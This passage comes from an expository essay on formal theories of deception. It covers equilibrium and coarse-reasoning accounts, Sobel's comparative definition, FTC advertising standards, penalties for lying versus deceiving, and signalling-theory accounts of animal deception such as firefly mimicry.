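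Their main example is a game that two players play twice. In each round, a leader chooses Up or Down while an observer chooses Left or Right, and the observer pays the leader the amount in this table. (The 2005 version gives the leader a third action, which she never uses in the equilibrium below, so Sobel leaves it out.)

| | Observer plays Left | Observer plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 5 | 3 |
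| Leader plays Down | 0 | 7 |

Half the leaders are simple and half are clever. A simple leader knows only that the observer plays Left half the time over the two rounds, so she plays Up in both, expecting to earn 4 a round instead of 3.5. A clever leader fully understands the observer's strategy and plays Up in the first round and Down in the second.

The observer knows that simple leaders always play Up and that clever ones play Up half the time. Both facts are true, but he does not know in which round clever leaders play Up. When he sees Up in the first round, he applies Bayes' rule to these averages:

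credence that the leader is simple = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 2/3.

With the true strategies, the calculation is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/2.

Both types always start with Up, so seeing it should not have changed his mind at all.

The observer now expects Up in the second round with probability 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6. His expected loss is then 5/6 · 5 ≈ 4.17 from Left and 5/6 · 3 + 1/6 · 7 ≈ 3.67 from Right, so he plays Right. A clever leader plays Down and gets 7. Over the two rounds she gets 12, a simple leader gets 8, and the observer loses 10 on average. In the ordinary equilibrium he would lose only 70/9 ≈ 7.8.

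The observer has made two mistakes, and the trick works only with both. He should play Right only if the probability of Up is above 7/9. If he kept the correct credence of 1/2 but still thought that clever leaders might play Up in the second round, he would put the probability of Up at 3/4 and play Left. If his credence were 2/3 but he knew that clever leaders always play Down in that round, he would put it at 2/3 and also play Left.

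People may lump the two rounds together because they need enough observations in each category to learn anything from it, as Jehiel and Mohlin (2025) argue in *Categorization in Games*. Narrow categories fit each situation better but contain fewer cases, so a sensible person may accept some coarseness. Without such a reason, a theorist could choose the categories freely and explain almost any mistake. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) also provide some experimental support in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, reporting that a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely can account for their data.

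Coarse reasoning broadens the equilibrium account but does not refute it. The observer has no false information about the leader, but he gets her strategy wrong because he treats an average as if it applied to each round. Ettinger and Jehiel agree with Kartik and colleagues that nobody can deceive a hearer who understands the speaker's strategy perfectly.

### Right on average and wrong this time

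Many people will find that conclusion hard to accept, because a hearer who understands the speaker's strategy perfectly can still be badly wrong about a particular case. Suppose the share in the earlier example has a quality of 31. The analyst calls it good, and the investor puts in 65, which is 34 too much. If she had called it poor, he would have put in 15, which is only 16 too little. Sobel notes that the investor knows this will sometimes happen, but he can prevent it only by ignoring her, which would leave him worse off on average.

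A defender of the equilibrium account can say that the investor took a known risk and was unlucky. This is reasonable for somebody who buys hundreds of shares on the analyst's advice, since his errors balance out. It is much less convincing for the reporters who received the "Voltswagen" release. Suppose they correctly believed that one such release in a thousand is a hoax. They would have had an accurate picture of how companies behave, and they would still have printed a false story because Volkswagen lied to them.

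## The comparative account: would another message have left beliefs closer to the truth?

The "Voltswagen" release left reporters further from the truth than an honest one would have, however well they understood how companies behave. Sobel defines deception by asking whether, in the case at hand, the speaker had another message that would have left the hearer's beliefs closer to the truth.

### Lies, deception and damage

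Sobel takes his framework from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished between what a speaker says, how her hearers interpret it and what happens as a result. Suppose a car has had three owners and the seller says it has had one. We can tell that this is a lie from the accepted meaning of her words and what she believes alone. Whether it is deceptive also depends on what the buyer believes after hearing it and what he would have believed if she had said something else. Whether it does damage depends on what he then does and how much he gains or loses by it.

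In Sobel's definition, a message *m* is deceptive in a given situation if the speaker could have sent another message *n* such that

beliefs after *m* = *w* · (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − *w*) · (beliefs that exclude the truth),

where *w* is at least 0 and less than 1, and the beliefs after *n* give the truth some probability. In other words, the hearer ends up with the beliefs he would have had after *n*, diluted with something completely wrong. The odds of the truth against each alternative are then no better than they would have been after *n*, and against at least one alternative they are worse.

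A message *m* is strongly deceptive if the speaker could have sent a different message *n* such that

beliefs after *n* = *w* · (beliefs after *m*) + (1 − *w*) · (certainty of the truth).

Here *n* would have moved the hearer's present beliefs straight towards the truth, by lowering the probability of every false alternative in the same proportion. If there are only two possibilities, the two definitions coincide, and a message is deceptive whenever another message would have given the hearer a higher credence in the truth.

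Neither formula includes the speaker's intentions. Sobel thinks of deception as deliberate, but the speaker in his model knows the facts and can predict how the hearer will react to each message, so she always knows when she is deceiving him.

### The bluff on tails

Suppose the coin shows tails. If player *a* announces "tails", *b* is certain that it shows tails. If she announces "heads", his credence is 1/4 in tails and 3/4 in heads. So

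beliefs after "heads" = 1/4 · (beliefs after "tails") + 3/4 · (certainty of heads).

This fits the definition with *w* = 1/4, so the bluff is deceptive, and because the coin has only two sides, it is also strongly deceptive. This is true even though *b* knows how often she bluffs and has the correct credence. The definition concerns his beliefs before he uncovers the coin, so all three of her lies in 18 rounds deceive him, including the two he challenges.

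If the coin shows heads, her announcement of "heads" leaves *b* with a credence of 1/4 in the wrong side. The announcement is not deceptive, because her only other message would have made him certain of tails.

The less often *a* lies, the further each lie moves *b* from the truth. If she lies at rate *x*, his credence in heads after the message "heads" is 1/(1 + *x*), which is 3/4 at the equilibrium rate of 1/3 but 9/10 at a rate of 1/9.

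Sobel also defines a bluff as a deceptive act that the speaker would not choose if the hearer knew the truth. Player *a*'s lies are bluffs, because if *b* could see that the coin showed tails, he would challenge every time and she would do better to surrender. Sobel shows that in two-player games where one side's gains are the other's losses, an informed player who randomises in equilibrium is bluffing, except in unusual cases.

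### Messages that cannot deceive

If a hearer will believe the same thing whatever the speaker says, none of her messages can leave him closer to the truth than any other, so she cannot deceive him. This applies to the babbling equilibrium, and also to the student's denial, because the dean would believe the same thing after a confession.

A speaker also cannot deceive a hearer who can work out the exact truth from each of her messages, since no other message could bring his beliefs closer to it. The job applicants who exaggerate therefore deceive nobody, because every employer corrects for the exaggeration.

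An honest statement can deceive. Sobel mentions an earlier model of his in which the hearer does not know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. An enemy starts by telling the truth, which deceives the hearer by making him more confident that she is a friend. She exploits his trust later.

### When a deceptive message does damage

Sobel calls a message damaging in a given situation if another message would have led the hearer to a response that served him better. This test assumes that a message affects the hearer's payoff only through his response. That assumption is false in the coin game, where announcing "heads" also raises the stakes.

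Applying the test anyway gives the strange result that, on tails, *a*'s bluffing costs *b* nothing on average. He wins 1 euro if she surrenders. If she bluffs, he loses 1 euro when he passes, which he does a third of the time, and wins 2 when he challenges, for an average of 1/3 · (−1) + 2/3 · 2 = 1 euro. He loses money on the bluffs he falls for, but makes it up from the extra euro she loses when he catches her. So the test does not separate the effect of his beliefs from the effect of the stakes.

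A model by the economist Kristóf Madarász, which Sobel discusses, avoids this problem. The following numbers make it resemble the coin game. A branch of a company has done well or badly, with equal probability. The manager knows which and reports to the owner, who then estimates the result on a scale from 0 (badly) to 1 (well) and loses 16 times the square of his error. Before estimating, the owner can pay for an audit that reveals the truth. The fee is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, and only the owner knows it. The manager earns 3 for a good report but pays 8 if an audit shows it to be false.

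In equilibrium the manager always reports good results truthfully and lies about a third of the bad ones. After a good report, the owner's credence that the result is good is therefore 3/4, as in the coin game. If he does not audit, his best estimate is 3/4 and he expects to lose 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 9 = 3, so he audits when the fee is below 3, which is 3/8 of the time. A lie earns the manager 3 − 3/8 · 8 = 0 on average, the same as admitting the bad result, so she has no reason to change how often she lies.

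Each of her lies deceives the owner and harms him. If she had admitted the bad result, he would have estimated 0 and lost nothing. After a lie, he loses either 9 or the audit fee.

He should still listen to her. If he ignored her reports, he would audit when the fee was below 4 and otherwise estimate 1/2 and lose 4, for an average loss of 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 4 = 3. If he listens, he loses nothing after a bad report, which he gets a third of the time. After a good report he loses 3/8 · 1.5 + 5/8 · 3 ≈ 2.4 on average, so his overall average loss is about 1.6. Ignoring her would ensure that she never deceived him, but it would nearly double his average loss.

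Deception does not always harm the person deceived. Suppose a patient has illness A but might, for all he knows, have B or C instead. One message would leave him with credences of 40% in A, 40% in B and 20% in C. The doctor sends another, which leaves him with 20%, 20% and 60%. His message is deceptive because the patient's new beliefs are an equal mixture of those the first message would have produced and certainty that he has C. A drug cures both A and C but harms people with B, and the patient will take it only if he is at least 70% sure that he does not have B. After the first message he would be 60% sure and refuse the drug. After the second he is 80% sure, takes it and recovers.

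Sobel proves that this cannot happen if each situation has a single right action and every other action earns nothing. In that case, leaving aside ties between equally good actions, the hearer never does better after a deceptive message than he would have done after the alternative message that makes it deceptive. A strongly deceptive message never helps a hearer who does the best he can with his beliefs, whatever he wants, and it harms him whenever the better message would have changed his choice. In equilibrium, a speaker who wants the same as the hearer never damages him, since she would be hurting herself.

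A message can also do damage without being deceptive under Sobel's definition. When the analyst in the last section calls a share of quality 31 "good", the investor does worse than he would have done after "poor". But she uses "poor" only for shares below 30, so after hearing it he would have ruled out the true quality completely, and the definition therefore does not count "good" as deceptive. That result seems wrong, because the qualities he would consider possible after "poor" are, on average, less than half as far from the truth as those he considers possible after "good". The definition treats all false possibilities alike, however close they are to the truth. Sobel suggests that when situations have a natural order, a better definition would take distance into account.

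Sobel (2023) later develops this idea in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, giving several definitions of deception and matching each to a family of decisions. Within a family, one set of beliefs is more deceptive than another exactly when it does more damage. Four of these definitions follow.

| What the hearer has to decide | One set of beliefs is more deceptive than another if |
|---|---|
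| whether to accept an offer | it makes the wrong answer look more likely to be right |
| which option is the right one | the odds of the truth against the alternatives are worse (the original definition) |
| how much to buy, when quality is the lowest he considers possible | it exaggerates the quality more |
| anything at all | the other set lies on a straight line between it and the truth (strong deception) |

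The patient is deciding whether to take a drug, so the first row applies to him. By that definition, the deceptive message is the one that would have left him untreated, not the one that saved him.

This result is sensible, but it means we cannot tell whether a message is deceptive without knowing what the hearer has to decide. That is a problem for public announcements, whose hearers may face very different decisions. A message that is strongly deceptive for one hearer is strongly deceptive for every hearer who starts with the same beliefs, but strong deception is rare when there are more than two possibilities.

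### Partial disclosure

Sobel has two objections to what may seem a more natural test, comparing the hearer's beliefs before and after a message. Suppose a superstitious hearer becomes more confident of heads whenever player *a* speaks, whatever she says. If the coin shows tails, she would count as deceiving him under this test, even though her choice of words doesn't affect his beliefs. She would also have no way to speak without deceiving him.

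Neither objection applies to a rational hearer who knows the speaker's strategy. If all her messages leave him with the same beliefs, these must be the beliefs he started with. In every situation, she has at least one message that does not lower the probability he assigns to the truth. So for such hearers, the choice between the two tests depends mainly on what one thinks of speakers who tell only part of the truth.

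Suppose a phone's battery lasts 6 hours. The seller knows this and could prove it, but says only that it lasts "at least 5 hours". The buyer thinks that this is all she knows. He had considered every whole number of hours from 1 to 10 equally likely, so his credence in the correct figure rises from 1/10 to 1/6. He is better informed than before, but the statement is deceptive under Sobel's test because the exact figure would have made him certain. Under the same test, a player *a* who announces "heads" on every toss can also deceive. When the coin lands tails, her announcement leaves *b*'s credence at 1/2, where it started, but it deceives him if he would have believed "tails".

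Many people would object, as Mahon does to Chisholm and Feehan's negative deception, that the phone seller has only withheld information. Sobel accepts that partial disclosure is deceptive when full disclosure is possible. He proposes calling a message "persuasive" if it makes the hearer act differently than he would have on his earlier information.

One defence of the test is that it compares a message only with others the listener would have believed. The analyst does not deceive the investor by withholding the exact quality of a share, because he would not believe an exact figure from her. But this also lets a speaker with a bad reputation withhold more than a trusted one before she counts as deceptive under the test.

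The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, takes a narrower view of omissions. The FTC (1983) considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they do. Sobel thinks his definition of deception is consistent with the first part of this standard. The second part resembles his concept of damage, which he keeps separate from deception. The commission has reason to combine them because its job is to protect consumers.

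Sobel notes that the FTC's standard also covers omissions, but the FTC's policy statement says that "not all omissions are deceptive", even if consumers would benefit from the information. An omission is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading, such as a claim or a reasonable expectation. A shop that offers a product for sale implies that the product works, so the shop must tell buyers if it doesn't. But the commission rejected a proposal to require nutritional information in food advertisements regardless of what they claimed. The phone seller's omission would probably not be deceptive either, unless "at least 5 hours" led reasonable buyers to expect more than 6.

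The two standards agree more closely on exaggeration. The commission generally ignores claims that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, just as Sobel does not count a lie as deceptive if the hearer fully discounts it. But the commission objected when a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertisement made grossly exaggerated claims and the phrase could make them more believable. It also says that misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to make a claim deceptive.

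Sobel later applies his approach to advertisements for Kellogg's Frosted Mini-Wheats, which claimed that children who ate the cereal were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. Kellogg's had a study to support this claim, but half of the children in it showed no improvement. The FTC argued that the claim was misleading although not literally false. Sobel's approach supports the FTC's argument, because the company could have described the evidence in full.

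### Comparison with what the hearer expects

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, use a different benchmark. They define a speaker as deceiving a hearer if she departs from her equilibrium strategy and so gives him a different belief from the one he should have had. By this definition, nobody deceives anyone in equilibrium. Player *a*'s bluffs are not deceptive as long as she bluffs on only one tails in three, because *b* already expects that many.

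Their main example shows how much this differs from Sobel's view. Suppose one used car in three is sound. A buyer will buy a car only if his credence that it is sound is at least 1/2, and the seller wants to sell every car. If she doesn't mind deceiving him, she would call every car sound, so he ignores her and buys nothing. Now suppose she does mind, and making him certain of something false bothers her as much as a sale pleases her. Then there is an equilibrium in which she tells the truth and sells a third of her cars.

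A seller who could never bring herself to deceive the buyer would do even better. She could call every sound car and half of the bad ones "sound", which out of six cars would be two sound ones and two bad ones. After hearing "sound", the buyer would have a credence of exactly 1/2 that the car is sound, so he would buy all four. She never deceives him by Eilat and Neeman's definition, but by Sobel's she deceives him about two cars in six.

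The buyer gains nothing from her scruples. If he ignored her, he would miss two sound cars, and if he listens, he buys two bad ones, which is equally costly in this example. Eilat and Neeman measure whether a speaker keeps to the practice her hearer relies on. That matters for trust, but it doesn't guarantee that the hearer learns anything useful.

### Penalties for lying and for deceiving

Some people seem to care more about not deceiving others than about not lying. Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025), in *Deception Aversion*, designed a laboratory game in which the two motives can conflict, and many participants lied to avoid deceiving somebody. They estimate that 30% of participants were averse to deception.

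The authorities have to decide which of the two to punish. Sobel later notes that heavy penalties for deception can force speakers to reveal everything they know, which helps hearers and sometimes speakers. But a speaker whom everybody ignores deceives nobody, so the penalties could instead lead to an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. If disclosure is expensive, strict rules can hurt both sides by driving firms out of business.

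Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, compare the two kinds of penalty in a single model. One of their illustrations is a job applicant's résumé. She knows her ability, but she has to describe it in terms of grades and job titles, which measure it imperfectly. A literally true report therefore equals her ability plus an error, which she knows and the employer does not. She wants him to have a high estimate of her ability, and her payoff is

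estimate − (*c*/2) · (report − literally true report)² − (*e*/2) · (estimate − ability)².

*c* sets the penalty for untruth, and *e* sets the penalty for distorting the employer's belief. The figures below apply the formulas to a case where ability and the error each have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Penalty for untruth, *c* | Penalty for distorted belief, *e* | Average exaggeration | Employer's remaining uncertainty | Applicant's average cost |
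|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 20% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 6% | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 20% | 0.71 |

The first three rows show the effect of raising the penalty for distorted belief. The applicant departs from the literal truth to correct for misleading grades, so her report becomes more informative. The employer then relies on it more, which makes exaggeration more tempting, and she exaggerates more. He expects the exaggeration and subtracts it, so it does not mislead him.

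In the last two rows, raising the penalty for untruth has the opposite effects. She exaggerates less but stays closer to the literal truth, including its errors, so he learns less. With no penalty for distorted belief, she passes on the whole error, and raising the penalty for untruth only reduces her exaggeration.

The employer corrects for the applicant's exaggeration, so she cannot raise his average estimate, and the penalties are on average a pure loss to her. A higher penalty for distorted belief always makes her worse off, but a higher penalty for untruth can make her better off because she then exaggerates less.

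There are two ways to make her report almost fully informative. One is to cut the penalty for untruth almost to zero while keeping some penalty for distorted belief, but then her exaggeration and the total penalty she bears both grow without limit. (If the penalty for untruth is exactly zero, nothing ties her report to the facts, and in the kind of equilibrium that Bertomeu and Cheynel study it conveys nothing.) The other is to make the penalty for distorted belief very high, which keeps her total penalty finite.

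The least costly policy for the speaker, among those that lead to almost full disclosure, therefore combines a very high penalty for deception with a moderate penalty for untruth. Bertomeu and Cheynel describe this policy as having "some tolerance for lying". In the example, the best value of *c* is 1, and the applicant's average cost then approaches 1. If *c* were half or twice as large, the average cost would approach 1.25.

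Punishing distorted beliefs would be hard in practice, because a court would have to find out what the hearer believed and why, rather than just compare a statement with the facts. The result also depends on the simple form of the model, in which reports and estimates follow linear rules, and Bertomeu and Cheynel leave open whether other equilibria would be more efficient.

Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an extra penalty that depends on untruth and distorted belief together. Combined with a very high penalty for deception, it can produce almost full disclosure while reducing the speaker's average cost almost to zero, because it softens the punishment for lies that mislead nobody. Taken literally, their formula would sometimes pay speakers instead of fining them. They say it should be read only as representing the idea that a lie deserves a heavier penalty if it also misleads.

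## The signalling account: deception without intention or language

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to attract mates, and eat the males that come. The biologist James Lloyd investigated this behaviour, and *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) uses it as a case study of deception in animals. It is hard not to call this deception, but the traditional definition requires an intention to cause a false belief, and a firefly presumably has no intentions about beliefs. Meaning is also a problem, because Sobel identifies lies by the accepted meanings of words, and a flash has no meaning until fireflies use it.

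### How a signal comes to carry information

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic model in 1969. A sender sees what state the world is in and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. (Signalling theorists say "sender" and "receiver" because many of the animals they study do not speak.) Suppose that a predator is nearby half the time, and that one monkey can see it and can either bark or whistle. The other monkey can flee or stay. Both get the same payoff:

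| | Receiver flees | Receiver stays |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | 1 | 0 |
| No predator | 0 | 1 |

The monkeys need neither language nor reasoning to solve this problem, as Skyrms (2008) shows in *Signals*. In a simple model, the sender has one urn for each state, each containing a "bark" ball and a "whistle" ball. The receiver has one urn for each call, each containing a "flee" ball and a "stay" ball. Each monkey draws a ball from the relevant urn, performs the act named on it and puts it back. If the receiver's act suits the state, each monkey also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. At first the calls are random and carry no information about the state. But if the sender happens to bark at a predator and the receiver happens to flee, both become slightly more likely to do the same again. Mathematicians have proved that this process leads, with probability 1, to a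 system in which one call, determined by chance, goes with predators and the other with safety.

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. If the sender barks 80% of the time when there is a predator and 20% of the time when there is none, a bark raises the probability of a predator from 1/2 to 4/5. Once the monkeys have finished learning, a bark raises it to 1. These probabilities depend only on how often the sender gives each call in each state and need not be anybody's credences, so the model also works for bacteria.

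The model explains why the guide and the hiker both take "left" to mean left, which the equilibrium account could not. One of the two possible conventions becomes more common by chance, and success then reinforces it.

### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms's definition of deception, in the published version of *Signals* (2010), has two parts. A signal is misleading if it moves probabilities the wrong way, either by lowering the probability of the actual state or by raising that of any other. It is deceptive if this misinformation is also "sent systematically and benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver", in the words that Fallis and Lewis quote in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. (This is Peter Lewis, not David.)

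The benefit to the sender replaces the intention required by the traditional definition. Any animal may send a misleading signal by mistake, but if the signal benefits the sender, natural selection or learning will make it more common, so it is no accident that receivers keep being wrong. Skyrms measures benefit and harm by comparing what each side gets with what it would have got if the receiver had known the actual state.

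Player *a*'s bluffs in the coin game meet both conditions. When the coin shows tails, announcing "heads" lowers the probability of tails from 1/2 to 1/4. She then loses one euro to *b* on average, whereas she would lose two if he knew the truth.

### Ruling out a false possibility

The definition has problems when there are three possible states. Skyrms's main example is a game to which Fallis and Lewis add a story about courtship. In the story, a species has equal numbers of terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females, and a male who cannot tell them apart chooses where to mate. The table gives the female's payoff first.

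| | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and the male takes them to the beach. Aquatic females send a different signal, and he takes them to the water. An amphibious female's signal rules out "aquatic". This raises the probability of the true state, "amphibious", from 1/3 to 1/2, but it raises the probability of a false one, "terrestrial", by the same amount. The signal is therefore misleading by Skyrms's test. It also counts as deceptive, because she gets 10 instead of 2 and the male gets 8 instead of 10.

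Fallis and Lewis answer with a shell game in which a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so the probabilities change as they did for the male, from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. You have clearly learned something, even though the probability that the ball is under one of the empty cups has gone up. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, similarly objects that what the female says is true, although she says less than she knows.

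Skyrms's test can also classify both a change in probabilities and its reversal as misleading. Suppose the first of three equally likely states is the actual one. A signal that changes their probabilities to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 counts as misleading because it raises the probability of the second state. A later signal that restores the original probabilities also counts as misleading because it raises the probability of the third.

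Fallis and Lewis propose to ask instead whether the probabilities as a whole have become less accurate. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the gap between each state's probability and the truth (1 for the actual state, 0 for the others), squares the gaps and adds them up. For the amphibious female, the score is

(1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3 before the signal, and

(1/2)² + (1/2)² + 0² = 1/2 after it.

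A lower score is better, so the signal informs the male. The logarithmic measure, which depends only on the probability of the actual state, gives the same result. Fallis and Lewis do not choose between the measures, because the results match in all of their examples.

Some signals still fail the repaired test. Suppose 7/9 of terrestrial females but only 2/9 of amphibious ones send a signal that we can read as "I am terrestrial", and the rest send "I am amphibious". When an amphibious female sends the first signal, the probability of the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9 and the Brier score rises from 0.67 to 1.21. The male's best choice is still the beach, so she gets 10, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Fallis and Lewis regard this as a clear case of deception. However, it is a weak example of *benefiting* from deception, because the male would also have gone to the beach,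 and she would have gained just as much, if the two kinds of female had shared one signal and he couldn't tell them apart.

They also revise the second part of the definition. They drop the requirement that the signal harm the receiver, since people tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. They also require the sender's benefit to explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. In another of their games, a female gets 4 from a misleading signal and would have got 0 if the male had known what she was. Skyrms counts this as a benefit. But she would have got 12 from a signal that gave the male no information, so selection would tend to eliminate the misleading one. They give no general formula for the right kind of benefit, but they accept that being part of an equilibrium is a good explanation of why a signal persists. Player *a*'s bluffs are part of an equilibrium, so they are deceptive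 on the revised definition too.

### Fair arrangements that count as deceptive

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel that turns states into acts, and thinks it is a mistake to judge signals one at a time. He uses information theory to calculate how much information the channel must carry to keep each side's losses below a given level. In the courtship game, the equilibrium in which females get what they want has a mirror image in which the male never goes to the beach. Both channels carry the same amount of information and differ only in which kind of female they single out. He argues that if the first is manipulation by the females, the second is manipulation by the males.

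He then describes a compromise exactly halfway between them.

| Arrangement | Female's average payoff | Male's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best for females | 10 | 8.67 |
| Halfway | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Best for males | 4.67 | 10 |

In his version of the compromise, there is one signal for each place, and the male goes where the signal directs him. Terrestrial females signal "beach" 70% of the time and "land" 30%. Amphibious females signal "beach" 30% of the time and "water" 70%, and aquatic females always signal "water". When an amphibious female signals "beach", she lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 0.3 and gets a payoff of 10 instead of 2. Her signal is deceptive according to Skyrms, and Martínez checks that it also fails Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test. Yet a fully cooperative team might choose this arrangement because it is fair to both sides.

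The objection is strong against Skyrms but weaker against Fallis and Lewis. Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females each signal "beach" half the time and otherwise reveal their type, and aquatic females have a fourth signal of their own. The average payoffs are again 7.33 and 9.33, but after "beach" the male now assigns probability 1/2 to terrestrial and 1/2 to amphibious, which is more accurate than his starting probabilities. So the compromise does not have to mislead anyone, at least if a fourth signal is available. A fair arrangement can also contain deception without paradox. If two people take turns as player *a* in the coin game, the game is fair, but each still ends up further from the truth whenever the other bluffs.

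The blogger Zack M. Davis (2021), in *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, tests Martínez's view on the example of a public health agency that advises people not to buy face masks because it wants to save them for doctors. If signals only link states to acts, nobody can object that the advice was dishonest. Davis accepts this, but he still wants to distinguish signals designed to reflect the facts from signals designed to control other people. One reader replied that the agency would lose credibility, and with it some of its influence over people's later behaviour. A model in which the two sides settle on a channel omits this loss.

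### Can a signal be false?

Fallis and Lewis's repair has an awkward consequence for the fireflies, which Davis illustrates with a numerical example in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (2020). In the example, a male explores part of a forest that may contain a mate, a predator or nothing.

| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he sees a flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, if only mates flash | 1 | 0 | 0 |
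| After a flash, if predators flash too | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first predator to copy the flash misleads males badly, because they still respond as if only mates flashed. But once males have adapted to the mimicry, a predator's flash raises the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. Fallis and Lewis therefore conclude that the flash is sneaky but no longer deceptive. Davis compares this with a corporate executive's question of whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows the executives are lying.

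A reader's reply to Davis gives a counterexample to this conclusion. Suppose 98% of people are truthful, half of them good and half evil, and the rest are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. The probability that he is good rises from 49% to 96%, while the probability that he is an evil liar rises only from 2% to about 4%. If he is a liar, he has misled you into thinking he is probably good, even though you knew exactly how common liars are.

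The same reasoning applies to the male firefly. If he cares only whether there is a mate, a predator's flash lowers the probability that there is none from 2/3 to 1/3, which is less accurate. The accuracy test gives different answers depending on how finely we divide the possibilities, and it seems sensible to use the division that matters to the receiver's decision.

Another reader's example shows that the choice of measure matters too. A searcher thinks an object is equally likely to be to the north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses point her towards it, and a third point her in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". Her probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the lie is informative by the logarithmic measure. But her probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, her Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89, and she walks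 the wrong way. Fallis and Lewis could stay neutral between the measures only because they did not consider cases like this.

These replies explain how a liar can mislead people who know the odds, but not what makes his statement *false*, which is Davis's main question. If somebody points at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time, saying "dog" each time, a child could conclude that he lies a fifth of the time, or that "dog" means "probably a dog, but perhaps a tree". If a signal means whatever its use makes probable, the second conclusion is right and nobody ever lies. The predator's flash, for example, would mean "mate or predator", which is true.

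Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, reject that answer because it would also rule out falsehood in human conversation. They distinguish a signal's information from its content, which comes only from situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. *Photinus* males and females both gain when the flash brings them together, so the flash means "I am a *Photinus* female, ready to mate", and a predator who sends it is signalling something false. Likewise, "wolf" still means wolf however often the boy cries it for fun. A signal's content does not depend on how often the signal is true, since in some species most alarm calls are false. Davis adopts this solution and adds that a lie cannot exist without a shared system of signals.

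Capuchin monkeys show how such a system can survive a good deal of lying. In an experiment that Skyrms and Barrett describe, researchers put pieces of banana on platforms, and subordinate monkeys gave false predator alarms to scare dominant ones away from the food. The dominant monkeys fled about 40% of the time. Skyrms and Barrett simulate something similar with the urn model. After the signals have acquired their meanings, the sender gets a chance to steal food in a quarter of rounds, all of them without a predator. It usually learns to call "predator" in those rounds, and the call keeps its meaning. If such chances become much more common, the lies eventually destroy the meaning.

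In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) reach a similar result by asking which states keep a signal in use. One of their examples closely resembles the coin game. A quarter of males are of high quality, and they always give a display that reduces a low-quality male's payoff by twice as much as a high-quality male's. A third of low-quality males give it anyway, so it is right only half the time, and females accept half of the males who give it. Compared with having no signals, both sides gain only when the male is of high quality. The display therefore means "high quality", and is false when a low-quality male gives it. He deceives a female if she accepts him, and otherwise has only tried to.

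Neither account of content gives player *a*'s "heads" a meaning within the coin game, because whatever one player wins the other loses. The word gets its meaning from ordinary conversation, where people usually have some common interest in being understood. Without that background, her announcement would still leave *b* further from the truth when the coin lands tails, but there would be no reason to call it false.

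In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis give up their verdict on mimicry and offer their own account of content, on which a mimic does mislead and deceive the receiver.

### What benefit cannot replace

A definition of deception that doesn't require intention can cover fireflies, monkeys, bacteria and perhaps simple machines. It also makes deception easier to study, because researchers can record how often a signal occurs in each state of the world and who gains from it, but can only infer an intention.

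One limitation of appealing to benefit is that it explains only signals that recur. Volkswagen announced its change of name once, so no history of selection or learning can show that the falsehood was not an accident. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) propose that a trait is deceptive if its function is to make the receiver represent the world falsely, by partly copying something else. In orchids and fireflies, this function comes from natural selection. For human statements, they suggest, it may come from the speaker's intentions, which would make deception depend on intention again in the very cases that worried the philosophers.

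Their definition also covers animals that send no signal, such as a stick insect that looks like a twig. It covers the double bluff too, in which you truthfully tell someone who distrusts you that a road is dangerous so that he will think it is safe. The accuracy test can count the double bluff as deception, but a definition that requires a false signal cannot.

The other drawback concerns blame. Suppose an astrologer sincerely believes her predictions, which are usually wrong but bring in customers. She regularly leaves people further from the truth and profits from it, so she meets the signalling theorists' conditions for deception as fully as a fraud who invents his predictions. Most people would say that she misleads her customers but that only the fraud deceives his, and the two differ in what they believe and intend.

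## Can a hearer who knows the odds of a lie still be misled?

In equilibrium, player *b* knows how often *a* bluffs and gives every "heads" the right credence. Yet in three rounds out of 18, his belief ends up further from the truth than it began. In those rounds, *a* has misled him on the comparative and signalling accounts, but not on the logical and equilibrium accounts.

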